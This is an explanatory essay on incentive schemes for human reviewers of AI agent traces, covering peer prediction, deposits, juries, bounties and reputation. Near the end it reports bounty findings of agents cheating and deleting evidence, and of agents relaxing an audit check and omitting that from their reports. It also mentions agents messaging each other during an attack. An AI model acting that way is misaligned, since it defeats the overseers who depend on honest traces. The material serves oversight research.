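Planted cases cover only the kinds of misbehaviour that an organiser already understands. For other traces, the right verdict may be unknown, but the organiser can still give the same trace to two reviewers and compare their reports. Peer prediction is a family of payment rules that score each report against other reviewers' reports, without needing a known correct answer.

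### Why plain agreement fails

The simplest rule pays two reviewers whenever their verdicts match. In a 2004 computer game based on this rule, two players saw the same image and scored if they typed the same word, which gave AI researchers a cheap supply of labels. Online juries that pay members for voting with the majority use nearly the same rule.

Suppose 2% of traces are bad, and careful readers catch 80% of the bad ones and wrongly flag 5% of the good ones. Two careful readers agree on a bad trace with probability 0.8² + 0.2², or 0.68, and on a good one with probability 0.95² + 0.05², or 0.905. Overall, they agree with probability

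0.02 × 0.68 + 0.98 × 0.905 = 0.9005.

A careful reader passes 93.5% of all traces, so a reviewer who passes every trace without reading it agrees with a careful reader 93.5% of the time and earns more than a second careful reader would. If both reviewers pass everything, they always agree.

Paying for plain agreement also penalises careful reviewers for honest reports. When a careful reviewer flags a trace, the chance that another careful reviewer flags it too is only 23%, because three-quarters of flags are false alarms. The first reviewer would earn more by passing the trace. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, gives the example of a player who recognises an Iberian lynx but types "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species. Similarly, a reviewer who notices something subtle in a trace has a reason not to report it, because another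 reviewer will probably miss it.

### Subtracting agreement across different traces

Two reviewers who pass everything agree just as often about different traces as about the same one. In 2013, Dasgupta and Ghosh used this fact to design a payment rule for questions with two possible answers. In *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016), Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues extended the rule to questions with more than two answers and called the result correlated agreement.

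The rule needs at least three traces. Both reviewers read trace A, one also reads trace B, and the other also reads trace C. They gain a point if their verdicts on A match and lose a point if their verdicts on B and C match. They must not know which traces the organiser will use for which comparison.

Someone who always passes matches a careful reader 93.5% of the time on the same trace and 93.5% of the time on different traces, so the average score is 0. Two careful readers agree about different traces with probability 0.935² + 0.065², or 0.87845. Their average score is

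0.9005 − 0.87845 = 0.02205.

Honest reporting now earns a higher expected score too. A reader who has found a problem expects to score 0.17 by flagging the trace and −0.17 by passing it.

To make careful reading worthwhile, each point must be worth at least 1/0.02205, or about 45, times the extra cost of careful reading. If careful reading costs a reviewer $23 more per trace than skimming, as in the earlier example, a point has to be worth about $1,040. The average payment is still only $23 per trace, because a careful reader gains a point on about 11% of traces and loses one on about 9%. If the results for different traces are independent, such a reader has roughly a one in four chance of owing money after a hundred traces.

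Few reviewers would accept that. The organiser could add a point to every score so that nobody loses money, but this would raise the average payment to about $1,070 per trace.

If *b* is the base rate, *c* the share of bad traces that readers catch and *f* the share of good ones they wrongly flag, the average score of two careful readers is

2*b*(1 − *b*)(*c* − *f*)².

The table keeps *c* at 80% and *f* at 5% and varies the base rate.

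| Share of traces that are bad | Average score of careful readers | Value of a point, as a multiple of the cost of reading |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.281 | 4 |
| 10% | 0.101 | 10 |
| 2% | 0.022 | 45 |
| 1% | 0.011 | 90 |
| 0.1% | 0.0011 | 890 |

As with accuracy bonuses, the stakes rise about tenfold when misbehaviour becomes ten times rarer. Planting bad traces helps here too. If planted traces make up 5% of the queue, the share of bad traces rises from 2% to about 7% and the multiple falls from 45 to 14. Skill matters even more because the formula squares it. If readers catch only 40% of bad traces, the multiple rises from 45 to about 210.

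These figures assume that two people read every trace. If only one trace in ten gets a second reader, each point must be worth ten times as much, as with spot checks.

The score is also the numerator of Cohen's kappa, which divides the agreement beyond chance by its maximum possible value. In the example that maximum is 0.12, so the two careful readers have a kappa of 0.18. An organiser who has measured kappa on a question can therefore estimate what the rule would cost. Careful people would earn almost nothing where kappa is near zero, as it sometimes was for the students who rated open-ended chatbot answers.

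Questions answered on a scale need the more general rule, correlated agreement. Shnayder and colleagues examined 325,523 marks that students on 17 online courses had given one another. When one marker gives an essay one star out of five, another will often give it two. If only exact matches count, markers can earn more by agreeing to report the same grade whether they think an essay deserves one star or two. Correlated agreement removes this incentive by counting two answers as a match whenever they occur together more often than chance would predict. With enough reports, the organiser can estimate which pairs of answers qualify. This would matter for reviewers who rate how serious an agent's misbehaviour was.

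### Treating a verdict as a forecast

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) proposed the original peer prediction method in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*. It turns each verdict into a forecast of what another reviewer will report, and scores that forecast with a proper scoring rule.

In the example, a careful reader should expect another careful reader to flag the trace with probability 23% after flagging it themselves, and 5% after passing it. The reader says only "flag" or "pass", and the organiser fills in the matching forecast of the other reader's answer. Under the Brier score, a reader who has found a problem expects a loss of 0.18 by flagging the trace and 0.21 by passing it. A reader who has found nothing expects a loss of 0.05 by passing and 0.08 by flagging. Both do best by being honest, even though the one who flags expects the other reader to disagree.

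As before, the scoring rule gives reviewers little reason to investigate. Careful reading reduces the expected loss by only 0.002 compared with passing every trace, because one reader's verdict does little to predict another's when bad traces are rare. Miller and colleagues note that the organiser can multiply all the payments by a constant to cover the cost of effort. Here the constant would have to be about 470 times that cost.

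The method also requires the organiser to know the base rate and how often readers flag each kind of trace, and reviewers have to accept those numbers. Miller and colleagues suggest estimating them from past ratings, but this is harder for misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.

Reviewers must also have no other clue to what the other reviewers will say. A reviewer who knows that the others tend to trust a certain agent can predict their verdicts better than the organiser's formula does, and may adjust the report to match. Miller and colleagues compare such reviewers to yes-men, who tell the boss what they think the boss already believes. They suggest asking about each relevant aspect separately, so that a reviewer can give a private opinion in one answer and a guess about other people's opinions in another.

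### The Bayesian truth serum

Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, removed the need for the organiser to know those numbers. Each person answers the question and predicts how everyone else will answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than people collectively predicted.

Suppose all reviewers predict that 7% of them will flag a trace, and 20% do. The score for an answer is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to its predicted share. A flag earns ln(0.20/0.07), or 1.05, and a pass earns ln(0.80/0.93), or −0.15. The minority who flagged the trace score higher because flags were more common than predicted. A separate score rewards reviewers for predicting the shares accurately.

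The method works because people who hold an opinion tend to think it is more common than other people do. A reviewer who sees a problem takes it as a sign that others will see it too, and expects people who missed it to underestimate the number of flags. This reasoning holds only if everyone started with the same beliefs about how common problems are, and Lehmann notes that people in published datasets often started with very different beliefs.

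Prelec's version also needs a large group, because it compares people's predictions of how common each answer will be with the actual shares. If sixteen people each spent an hour on a trace at $25 an hour, a single verdict would cost $400 before any bonus. Later versions work with two or three people but are more complicated.

### When everyone passes

The main objection to peer prediction is that reviewers may earn as much by ignoring the traces as by reading them. Under the original method, each reviewer's average loss in the example is 0.003 if everyone passes everything, compared with 0.059 if everyone reads carefully and reports honestly. A lone reviewer who starts reading does extra work for no gain, since the others' verdicts no longer depend on what is in the traces. Game theorists call this an uninformative equilibrium because nobody can gain by changing course alone and the reports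 contain no information. The Bayesian truth serum also has equilibria in which dishonest people earn at least as much as honest ones would.

Shnayder and colleagues cite a proof that in the simplest setting, where two reviewers each give a pass or flag verdict on a single trace, every payment rule that makes honesty an equilibrium also has an equilibrium that pays more and in which the verdicts carry no information about the trace.

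Later rules get round the proof by using more information. *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020) describes a version of the original method in which the honest equilibrium pays more than any other, but the organiser must still know everyone's initial beliefs. Correlated agreement gets its extra information from several traces, and pays nothing if everyone always gives the same verdict. *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016) generalises this approach by paying people according to how much information their reports reveal about one another's. People can't increase that information by distorting or ignoring what they have seen.

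The *Peer Truth Serum* (2017) pays more for matching on a rare answer. In the example, where careful readers flag 6.5% of traces, it would pay about 15 (1/0.065) for a matching flag and about 1.07 (1/0.935) for a matching pass. A reader who has found a problem expects 3.6 from flagging and 0.8 from passing. The organiser has to keep updating the frequencies from the reports, or reviewers could agree to flag everything and collect 15 each time.

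These rules make the lazy outcome less profitable but still possible. Under correlated agreement, if all the other reviewers pass everything, a careful reader scores 0, just as they do, despite spending hours reading. If half the other reviewers are lazy, the careful reader's average score halves and the necessary stakes double, from 45 to 90 times the cost of reading. Planted cases don't have this weakness, because the reward for catching one doesn't depend on what other reviewers do.

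### How people respond

Lehmann describes the first experimental test of peer prediction, which Gao and colleagues ran in 2014 with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Players repeatedly received a private signal and chose what to report. Those paid by peer prediction soon learned to coordinate on dishonest reports that paid more, while a group on fixed pay reported more honestly. The game made coordination unusually easy because it lasted many rounds and displayed all the possible payments. Learning the truth also took no effort, so workers on fixed pay had no opportunity to slack off. Shnayder and colleagues mention another experiment in which people did not settle on uninformative reports, perhaps because there were too many possible answers to coordinate on.

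Much of the apparent evidence for the Bayesian truth serum concerns the effect of telling people that honest answers will maximise their score. Most experiments told people this without explaining the formula. In one study, people who had to give real money donated 44% of their earnings, while people answering a hypothetical question said they would donate 77%. Adding the statement about honesty to the hypothetical question lowered that figure to 47%. But the statement is true only if everyone else is honest and the theory's other assumptions hold. Reviewers who work for the same organisation for months could find out that it is false, and might then distrust other instructions.

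Scoring people against a trusted group looks more promising. Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people to make ten forecasts. Some earned more for coming close to the forecasts of a separate team with an excellent record. This group was significantly more accurate than people on fixed pay. It was about as accurate as people paid according to the real outcomes, and spent as long on the questions as they did. An organiser could do the same with traces by having experts read a random sample and paying ordinary reviewers for predicting the experts' verdicts. That solves the coordination problem as long as the experts read the traces themselves.

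After reviewing more than 25 rules, Lehmann concludes that organisations should not adopt them yet. The evidence is sparse, and most of the rules are too complicated for the people they are supposed to motivate. Reviewers have little reason to change a verdict if they don't understand how it affects their pay.

### When everyone asks the same AI

All these rules reward reviewers for agreeing more than chance would predict, whatever they are agreeing about. Shnayder and colleagues warn that students could grade essays by length instead of quality. Suppose trace reviewers flag the longest tenth of traces and pass the rest. Two such reviewers always agree on the same trace, and their verdicts on different traces match 82% of the time. Their score under correlated agreement is the difference, 0.18, which is eight times what careful readers score.

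Reviewers would once have had to conspire to do this, but now they can get the same result separately by pasting each trace into the same AI model. If the model flags 6.5% of traces and gives everyone identical verdicts, people who copy it score 0.12, more than five times the reward for reading the traces themselves. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that up to 40% of Mechanical Turk workers used AI to do a summarising task.

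Zhang and colleagues propose that the organiser also run the items through an AI model, group them by its answers, and apply correlated agreement within each group. Among the traces that the model passed, for instance, reviewers who copied it will have passed everything. They therefore agree as often about different traces as about the same one, and score about zero. Careful reviewers still score above zero because they agree about some of the traces that the model got wrong.

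In the running example, this change lowers careful readers' average score only slightly, from 0.022 to 0.018, if the model is as accurate as they are and its mistakes are unrelated to theirs. A point must then be worth 55 times the cost of reading, up from 45. The change also suits an organisation that already has an automated judge, because it pays reviewers for what they add to the judge's verdicts.

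Zhang and colleagues tested the method on two sets of human labels. In one, Mechanical Turk workers had marked 3,459 social media comments as hateful, offensive or toxic, with five workers per comment. In the other, people recruited through Prolific had compared pairs of chatbot answers to 10,461 prompts. The researchers replaced some of these people with simulated cheats. Up to a fifth copied answers from an AI model, up to a fifth answered at random, and up to a fifth nearly always gave the most common answer.

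The table shows how well three scoring rules separated the original labellers from the cheats when the copied answers came from GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023. Each figure is the chance that a randomly chosen labeller outscored a randomly chosen cheat, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Labelling task | Plain agreement | Correlated agreement | Correlated agreement within groups |
|---|---|---|---|
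| Hateful comments | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Offensive comments | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Toxic comments | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Better chatbot answer | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

Grouping made little difference for the comments but a large difference for the chatbot answers. GPT-4's choices on the chatbot answers had matched an expert's more closely than two experts' choices matched each other, so ordinary correlated agreement often ranked copiers above honest people. In the worst tenth of trials, ordinary correlated agreement scored 0.43 or less, and the new method scored 0.77 or less. With AI answers for only half the items, the new method still beat ordinary correlated agreement in nearly all the cases tested.

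The test favoured the method because the organiser's answers came from the same model that the cheats had copied. When Zhang and colleagues used different models, grouping often left much of the copied agreement in place. An organiser who doesn't know which model reviewers use can calculate a score with each likely model and keep the lowest. Some of the original labellers may also have cheated, which would make the method look worse than it is. Nobody's pay depended on the scores, so the test measured how well the method catches cheats, not whether it would make people work harder.

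The theory covers people who copy an AI on some items and do honest work on the rest, but it offers much weaker protection against someone who reads an item and then blends their own opinion with the AI's. Blending may be the normal way to review long traces, as it was for METR's investigators, and an organiser may not want to discourage it. Zhang and colleagues leave to future research the question of how to tell useful assistance from cheating. Robertson and Koyejo's *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (2025) applies peer prediction to AI systems themselves.

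Zhang and colleagues also assume that human judgement is the standard to aim for. If the AI is much better than the reviewers, grouping by its answers removes most of what the reviewers get right and leaves the mistakes they share. Two reviewers fooled in the same way by an agent's plausible excuse would then earn money for agreeing.

### Where agreement could be useful

Payment for agreement makes most sense where bad traces are common. If an automated judge with the same error rates as the careful readers has already screened the queue, about a quarter of the traces it flags are bad, so "pass" is no longer a safe guess. If the readers' mistakes are unrelated to the judge's, a point needs to be worth only about five times the cost of reading, instead of 45 times. An organiser could use correlated agreement to pay for second opinions on those flagged traces. Reviewers checking the traces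 the judge passed would need another incentive, because only 0.4% of those are bad and a point would have to be worth over 200 times the cost of reading.

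## Deposits, juries and bounties

When "pass" is nearly always the right verdict, rewards for accuracy or agreement must be huge to give reviewers a reason to read carefully. A deposit creates the same incentive far more cheaply. The reviewer puts up money in advance and loses it if the verdict later proves wrong.

### What a deposit changes

In the effort model from *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, a reviewer paid 80 for each correct output catches four in five errors when the AI is wrong 1% of the time. The reviewer responds only to the difference of 80 between being right and being wrong, so a fee of 0.48 for each correct output and a deposit of 79.52 forfeited for each wrong one would have the same effect.

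| | Reward of 80 | Fee of 0.48, deposit of 79.52 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer gets if right | 80 | 0.48 |
| Reviewer gets if wrong | 0 | −79.52 |
| Expected pay with effort 0.8 | 79.84 | 0.32 |
| Expected pay with no effort | 79.20 | −0.32 |

The effort itself costs the reviewer 0.32, so a careful reviewer breaks even and a lazy one loses money.

The payer saves money by shifting risk to the reviewer. If full effort costs $25, as before, the fee is $24 and the deposit is $3,976. A careful reviewer has an 18% chance of losing at least one deposit over 100 traces, and a single loss exceeds the other 99 fees combined. People without $4,000 to spare can't take the job, however good they are, and cautious people may not want it. A smaller deposit would reduce these problems, but the payer would have to add every dollar taken off the deposit to the fee. With a $1,000 deposit, the fee for a correct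 verdict would be $3,000.

Reviewers would also lose their deposits for false alarms. A reviewer who wrongly flagged 2% of good traces would lose another $79 per trace on average, and would do better to stop flagging.

Deposits depend above all on somebody establishing which verdicts were wrong. If most misses go undetected, few reviewers lose a deposit for one, and a payer who rechecks only a sample has to raise the penalty to compensate. Planted cases, or sentinels, avoid this problem. If sentinels make up 5% of the queue, a $24 fee per trace and an $800 penalty for each missed sentinel also produce effort of 0.8. Average pay is then $16 per trace, half what the sentinel bonus costs, though the payer again has to discourage false alarms.

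### Juries that decide by majority

Another way to settle which verdicts were wrong is to let a jury vote. Kleros, an online arbitration service that runs on a blockchain, combines this with deposits. It works as follows:

1. People who want to be jurors put up a deposit in Kleros's own digital token.
2. When a dispute arises, the system draws jurors at random. Those who have put up more tokens can expect more votes.
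3. The jurors read the evidence and vote.
4. Jurors who voted for the winning side share the fees for the round and the deposits of those who didn't.
5. If someone appeals, new jurors vote, and the last vote determines who gets paid in every round.

Suppose three jurors each deposit $60 and stand to earn a $20 fee, and they vote two to one. The two in the majority split the $60 in fees and the dissenter's $60 deposit, so they get $60 each. If an appeal reverses the decision, the dissenter instead gets all the fees and the other two deposits, or $180. Jurors therefore have to predict what a later panel would decide, which gives them a reason to stick to a verdict they can defend.

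Kleros' *Uncommon answers* examines how this can fail when one outcome is much more common than the other. If a juror always votes for an outcome that wins a share *t* of cases, the strategy loses money only if the deposit is more than

*t*/(1 − *t*)

times the fee. That is 5.7 times at 85%, 19 times at 95% and 99 times at 99%. In Kleros's Humanity Court, the outcome "Reject from List" wins about 85% of the time, and the deposits have become rather large.

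A discussion on the Kleros forum, *Uneven outcome distribution possibly providing economic incentive for bad actors*, suggests why outcomes are so lopsided. People who start a dispute lose money if they are wrong, so they mostly start disputes they expect to win. The penalty that discourages frivolous disputes thus makes lazy voting more profitable. Lazy votes can also reinforce the imbalance by making the usual outcome more common. Kleros sets deposits partly from past outcomes, but those outcomes would look much the same whether jurors voted lazily or the cases were easy.

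A larger deposit could make trace review worse. When 2% of traces are bad, the careful readers from the earlier example, who catch 80% of bad traces and wrongly flag 5% of good ones, are right 94.7% of the time. Someone who passes every trace is right 98% of the time. If the final jury always reaches the right verdict, the careful readers lose their deposits more often than the person who passes everything. Deposits of this kind reward careful reading only if it is right more often than always giving the most common verdict.

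Kleros considers paying more for the rarer verdict. In its example, the usual outcome wins 95% of cases and careful jurors are right 99% of the time. If a careful reading costs $25, a juror would earn $12.50 for correctly choosing the usual outcome and about $270 for correctly choosing the rare one. This roughly halves the deposit needed on the usual outcome, to about $250. Average fees stay close to $25 because jurors rarely earn the larger payment.

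Another idea is to penalise jurors less for getting a close case wrong. Each juror would also predict how the others will vote, and a juror who cast an unpopular vote would lose less if the others had thought it plausible. In a second example, honest jurors under the current rules lose about 8.6 times the cost of their effort in 5% of cases. Under the new rule, they would lose about 5.5 times that cost in 4% of cases and about 9 times in 0.9%. Kleros has also considered making jurors explain their votes and letting others challenge those who don't, but an AI model can now write a plausible explanation for either verdict.

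### When majority payments find the truth

Caragiannis and Schwartzbach (2023), in *Outsourcing Adjudication to Strategic Jurors*, analysed whether payments like these can recover the right answer when jurors care only about money. In their main example, a well-informed juror who makes effort *x* reaches the right answer with probability

1 − e^(−*x*)/2.

With no effort, this is a coin toss. Some jurors are misinformed, and for them more effort makes the wrong answer more likely.

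Suppose every juror in the majority gets a payment *ω* and the rest get nothing. A well-informed juror who expects the majority to be right will add effort until the gain from a little more accuracy equals its cost, which happens when

*ω*e^(−*x*)/2 = 1.

The juror is then right with probability 1 − 1/*ω*. A juror paid 3 is right 67% of the time and a juror paid 5 is right 80% of the time, but a juror paid 2 or less makes no effort. A large jury can still be reliable at 67% accuracy if its members' mistakes are independent.

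However, no payment rule of this kind guarantees the truth. As with the original peer prediction method, there is always an equilibrium in which nobody makes an effort. Every equilibrium in which the jury is probably right has a mirror image in which all the jurors vote against their own findings and earn just as much. Caragiannis and Schwartzbach prove that an organiser who knows how effort affects accuracy can efficiently compute payments for any target share of correct votes above one half. These are the cheapest payments that make the target one of the possible equilibria without leaving jurors worse off on average.

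They also ran simulations to see which equilibrium juries would reach. In each, 100 jurors began by making some effort and voting honestly, then spent 50 rounds adjusting to how the others had voted. When jurors received a fixed payment for voting with the majority, verdicts were mostly random until the payment reached about 2.5. Above that, juries with enough well-informed members were nearly always right, and those with too few were nearly always wrong. Verdicts stayed close to random when jurors started with very little effort.

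The cheapest payments sometimes produced mostly random verdicts. This happened when Caragiannis and Schwartzbach aimed for exactly 75% correct votes and the jury was about evenly split between well-informed and misinformed members. The computed payments hardly changed when the vote was close, so jurors cut their effort, which made the next vote even closer. Requiring at least 75% correct votes worked much better.

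The model assumes that lazy jurors have only an even chance of being right, so it leaves out the main temptation in trace review. Majority juries, like other payments for agreement, therefore suit traces that somebody has already flagged better than they suit an ordinary queue.

### Paying for scores on Bittensor

Bittensor, a blockchain network, pays people to judge AI outputs on a much larger scale. In each of its separate markets, called subnets, "miners" run AI models or do related work, and "validators" score the results. Until a redesign in February 2025, 41% of a subnet's newly issued tokens went to its miners, 41% to its validators and the rest to its owner.

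The system weights each validator's scores in proportion to the tokens that the validator and others have staked on it. For each miner, it finds the highest score that validators with at least half of the stake gave or exceeded, and lowers any higher scores to that level. If a validator with 60% of the stake gives a miner 0.2 and all the others give 0.9, the miner's score is 0.2. Validators earn more if they have more stake and if their scores stay close to the consensus.

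*Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) examined almost two years of records from 64 subnets, up to the redesign. Within a subnet, the correlation between validators' earnings and their stakes was typically 0.80 to 0.95, where 1 is the maximum. The correlation between earnings and performance was about 0.5. Part of this difference is by design, because the formula multiplies a validator's influence by its stake.

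The performance measure records only how closely a validator's scores match those of other validators, so a validator who correctly spots a bad model that everyone else likes gets a low performance score. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of participants held most of the stake, so a handful of people could decide which scores counted as correct.

Lui and Sun tried three formulas that gave performance more weight, but none changed the correlations for validators by more than about 0.02. A limit on stakes looked more useful. When they recalculated past records ignoring any stake above the 88th percentile, the share of participants needed for a majority rose from 1–2% to about 20% in the typical subnet. In a live system, large holders could respond by splitting their tokens among several accounts.

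Validators can also copy each other's scores. Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem* explains that the scores are public, so a validator can submit something close to the latest consensus without evaluating any miners. The copier saves the work and may match the consensus better than an honest validator, whose measurements contain some noise. Taostats' *Weight Copying* adds that some miners ignore requests from validators with little stake. New validators therefore struggle to produce the good scores they need to attract stake, but they can copy other validators' scores instead.

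To discourage copying, Bittensor lets subnets hide scores until they are out of date, but this works only if miners' performance changes quickly enough to make old scores wrong. Some subnets also block known copiers from the data they need. According to TAO Daily's *TrustedStake Pledges to Fight Weight Copying*, a company that places people's tokens with validators claims that the difference in returns between copiers and honest validators is now negligible. The company has an interest in saying so, and equal returns would still favour copiers because they avoid the cost of evaluation.

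Copying old verdicts is less useful in trace review because each trace is new. But when several reviewers read the same trace, the organiser should keep every verdict secret until all the reviewers have submitted theirs.

### Bounties and false alarms

A bounty pays only for problems that readers find, so nobody earns anything by passing traces unread. Suppose 1% of traces are bad, and a careful reading costs $25 and catches 80% of the bad ones. Readers find a problem in one trace out of 125 on average, so a bounty of $3,125 covers the cost of reading. The payer spends an average of $25 per trace read, and readers can choose the traces that look most suspicious.

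The weakness is that false alarms cost the person who raises them so little. If a claim is accepted with probability *q*, the bounty is *B* and writing the claim costs *k*, it is worth submitting whenever

*qB* > *k*.

If a bounty pays $3,125 and producing a claim with an AI model takes $2 worth of someone's time, a one in 1,500 chance of winning is enough to make the claim worth submitting. The payer, rather than the people who submit the claims, bears the cost of checking them all.

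The bug bounty for curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet, attracted many false reports. Curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, describes this on his blog, including in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* and *The pressure* (2026). From 2019, an outside fund paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. More than 15% of reports used to be right, but the share fell below 5% in 2025 as people submitted AI-generated reports of problems that did not exist. If checking a report takes two hours, finding each real vulnerability went from taking about 13 hours of checking to more than 40.

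According to the LWN news site, Stenberg tried asking reporters to declare their use of AI, but they soon stopped admitting to it. He also banned some reporters, but they could open new accounts, and public shaming helped only a little. At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying for reports and moved them to a different platform.

In the trace example, a deposit of $350, returned only if the claim is accepted, would make it unprofitable to submit claims with less than a 10% chance of success. People had suggested that curl charge a small fee for each report, which would work like a deposit. Stenberg decided against this because international payments and refunds would create more work and a fee would put off some people with real findings.

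Reports fell sharply after the bounty ended, but curl had changed platforms at the same time, so the drop is weak evidence about the effect of money. Other open-source projects that paid bounties, such as Ruby and Node, had not seen a similar flood. When curl returned to its old platform in March, still without a bounty, the number of reports doubled again, but this time they were good. By April about 15–16% described real vulnerabilities, according to daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*, a summary of another of Stenberg's posts. Stenberg, who posts as bagder, was asked what curl had done to improve the reports and replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed".

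The good reports also made more work for curl's maintainers, because they arrived at four to five times the 2024 rate and each one needed checking and often a fix. Curl accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026 so that its maintainers could rest. Since 26 October, it has asked people to report minor vulnerabilities in public, where outsiders can help assess them. *Scrutinize our assessments* explains how to take part.

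Removing the bounty did not stop exaggerated reports either. In November, an Anthropic service that scans open-source code for free sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) reports that the maintainers confirmed five and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Of the other four, three were not bugs, and one proposed a fix that would have created the vulnerability it warned about. Curl had recently raised its threshold for calling something a vulnerability, which partly explains why so few were confirmed. But nobody was paid per finding, so AI tools can overstate problems even without a financial incentive.

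### Bounties on agent misbehaviour

Bounties on agents' behaviour are newer. *Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that Palisade Research, an AI safety group, held in August and September 2025. Contestants submitted a prompt and a test environment in which an agent might misbehave. The organisers ran an agent in each environment, had an automated judge look for misbehaviour in the trace, and then examined all the examples themselves. They received 295 entries and awarded nine of them prizes of $250 to $1,000, so the payout averaged about $13 per entry.

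In the winning entry, the agent had to solve a puzzle without writing any code, but it wrote a program to generate the moves. The game detected this and left a file recording the cheating, which the agent tried to delete. In another prize-winning entry, an agent relaxed an audit's definition of a suspicious transaction to pass a check, then did not mention the change in its account of the task.

Contestants could refine their prompts until an agent misbehaved, and the judging criteria included an entry's potential to go viral. Some winning prompts pressured the agent, for instance by telling it that it had to pass an audit to stay in service. The contest therefore produced vivid examples, but it can't show how often agents misbehave in ordinary use, because people paid to find misbehaviour have a reason to provoke it.

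In March 2026, OpenAI opened a permanent bounty programme, described in *Introducing the OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty program* (2026). It covers potentially harmful actions by the company's agents if the report shows "plausible and material harm". An attack that uses planted text to hijack another person's agent must work at least half the time to qualify.

Requirements like these make claims easier to check and discourage guesses, but they also exclude some serious problems. An attack that works one time in ten falls below OpenAI's threshold, yet it could still affect many people if an attacker repeats it often enough. Outsiders can also report only what they can see. OpenAI held the traces from the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, so outsiders could not have read them to find that OpenAI's agents were sending each other messages during the attack.

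Companies may hesitate to invite such reports. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (2025) found only five programmes that rewarded people for finding bias in AI systems. It lists obstacles including false reports, the work of checking claims, and the risk that a valid report will force a company to rebuild or withdraw a model.

A bounty that attracts no claims is hard to interpret, because nobody may have looked. An organiser can check by planting known bad traces among those it opens to bounty hunters. If the hunters find 15 of 20 planted traces, they have probably found most of the similar problems in the other traces. If they find only two, the lack of other claims is no reason to trust the rest.

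## Reputation as an incentive

Unlike a deposit, which puts a reviewer's savings at risk, reputation puts future earnings at risk, so it also works for people with no money to put up. It resembles deferred pay because careful reviewers earn part of their reward later, through steadier or better-paid work, and lose it if someone catches them doing careless work.

Let *s* be the value of the effort a reviewer saves by skipping a trace, *d* the chance that someone finds out, and *V* the future earnings that depend on good standing. Careful work pays when

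*dV* > *s*.

Suppose a reviewer saves $5 by skipping a trace but loses good standing worth $200 if caught. If the chance of being caught is 2%, the expected loss is $4, which is less than the saving, but at 5% it is $10, and the reviewer does better to read the trace.

Skipping a trace is hard to detect if the trace is good, because there is no mistake to find. If 1% of traces are bad and half of all misses come to light, each skipped trace has a 0.5% chance of being detected, and good standing would have to be worth more than $1,000 to deter skipping. Planted cases make detection more likely, since if they make up 5% of the queue, someone who passes everything unread fails on at least 5% of traces. But a careful reader who catches four in five planted cases still fails on 1% of traces, and would last only about 100 traces on average if a single failure ended the contract.

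The incentive also weakens towards the end of a job. A reviewer who earns $2 more per trace than they could elsewhere has $200 at stake with 100 traces to go, but only $80 with 40 to go. Avoiding a 5% chance of losing $80 is worth $4, which doesn't justify $5 of effort unless the next employer will also see the record.

### What a reputation system has to do

A reputation system has to record who gave each verdict and find out later which verdicts were right. It also has to stop people from escaping a bad record under a new name and give better work to those with better scores.

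Scores can matter a lot to the people who depend on them. *Designing Informative Rating Systems* (2018) cites a finding that an eBay seller's first negative rating turned weekly sales growth of 5% into a weekly decline of 8%. If those rates lasted ten weeks, sales would fall by 57% instead of rising by 63%. According to *Tapped out or barely tapped?*, most Mechanical Turk workers make a good effort because they worry about having their work rejected and their reputation damaged.

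Reputation is a weaker incentive when reviewers can start again under a new identity, because a good record is never worth more than it costs to rebuild. Suppose a new account is free, and newcomers earn $1 less per trace for their first 30 traces. A reviewer with a ruined record can then start again for $30, so a 5% chance of ruining it is an expected loss of only $1.50. A longer period of lower pay would make starting again more expensive, but it would also apply to honest newcomers. Researchers on Mechanical Turk commonly require at least 100 completed tasks, which excludes about 35% of workers. An organisation that verifies its reviewers' identities can largely avoid the problem of reviewers starting again under new ones.

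### Why ratings drift upwards

*Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2019) studied a large online labour market where employers rate the freelancers they hire. The average rating rose from 3.74 stars out of 5 at the start of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016. The share of jobs that earned five stars rose from 33% to 85%.

Private ratings suggest that public ratings did not rise simply because freelancers improved. For a time, the platform also asked employers whether they would hire the same person again, and promised to keep the answers private. Of those who answered "definitely not", 28.4% publicly gave more than four stars. After the platform switched to a numerical private rating, private scores fell over the following months while public scores for the same jobs rose slightly. Filippas and colleagues estimate from the wording of employers' written comments that lower standards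 caused more than half of the increase in public ratings over six years.

Fear of retaliation is part of the explanation. The platform revealed both sides' ratings at the same time, so nobody could answer a bad rating with another, but an angry freelancer could still complain or stop cooperating. In a survey, 20% of employers said they had felt pressure to leave a better public rating. Other employers did not want to harm a freelancer's prospects. This reluctance reinforces itself, because a bad rating does more damage when bad ratings are rare.

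After ten months, the platform began showing private scores to other employers, in batches that usually hid who had given which score. The scores started rising immediately, although the tone of written comments barely changed. Anonymity protected employers from retaliation, but they knew that the freelancer would now lose work over a low score. Average ratings also rose in four other marketplaces, all with rules against tit-for-tat ratings.

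Inflated ratings make it hard to tell which reviewers are careful. Suppose half of all reviewers are careful and earn five stars on 50% of jobs, while careless ones earn them on 16%. A reviewer who gets five stars on a job then has a 76% chance of being careful. If inflation raises those rates to 90% and 80%, the chance drops to 53%, barely above the 50% chance without a rating. An organisation that lets managers score trace reviewers, and then assigns work by those scores, should expect the scores to inflate too. Scores from planted cases are less prone to this because no manager has to decide whether to harm a colleague with a low score.

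### Approval rates that stopped working

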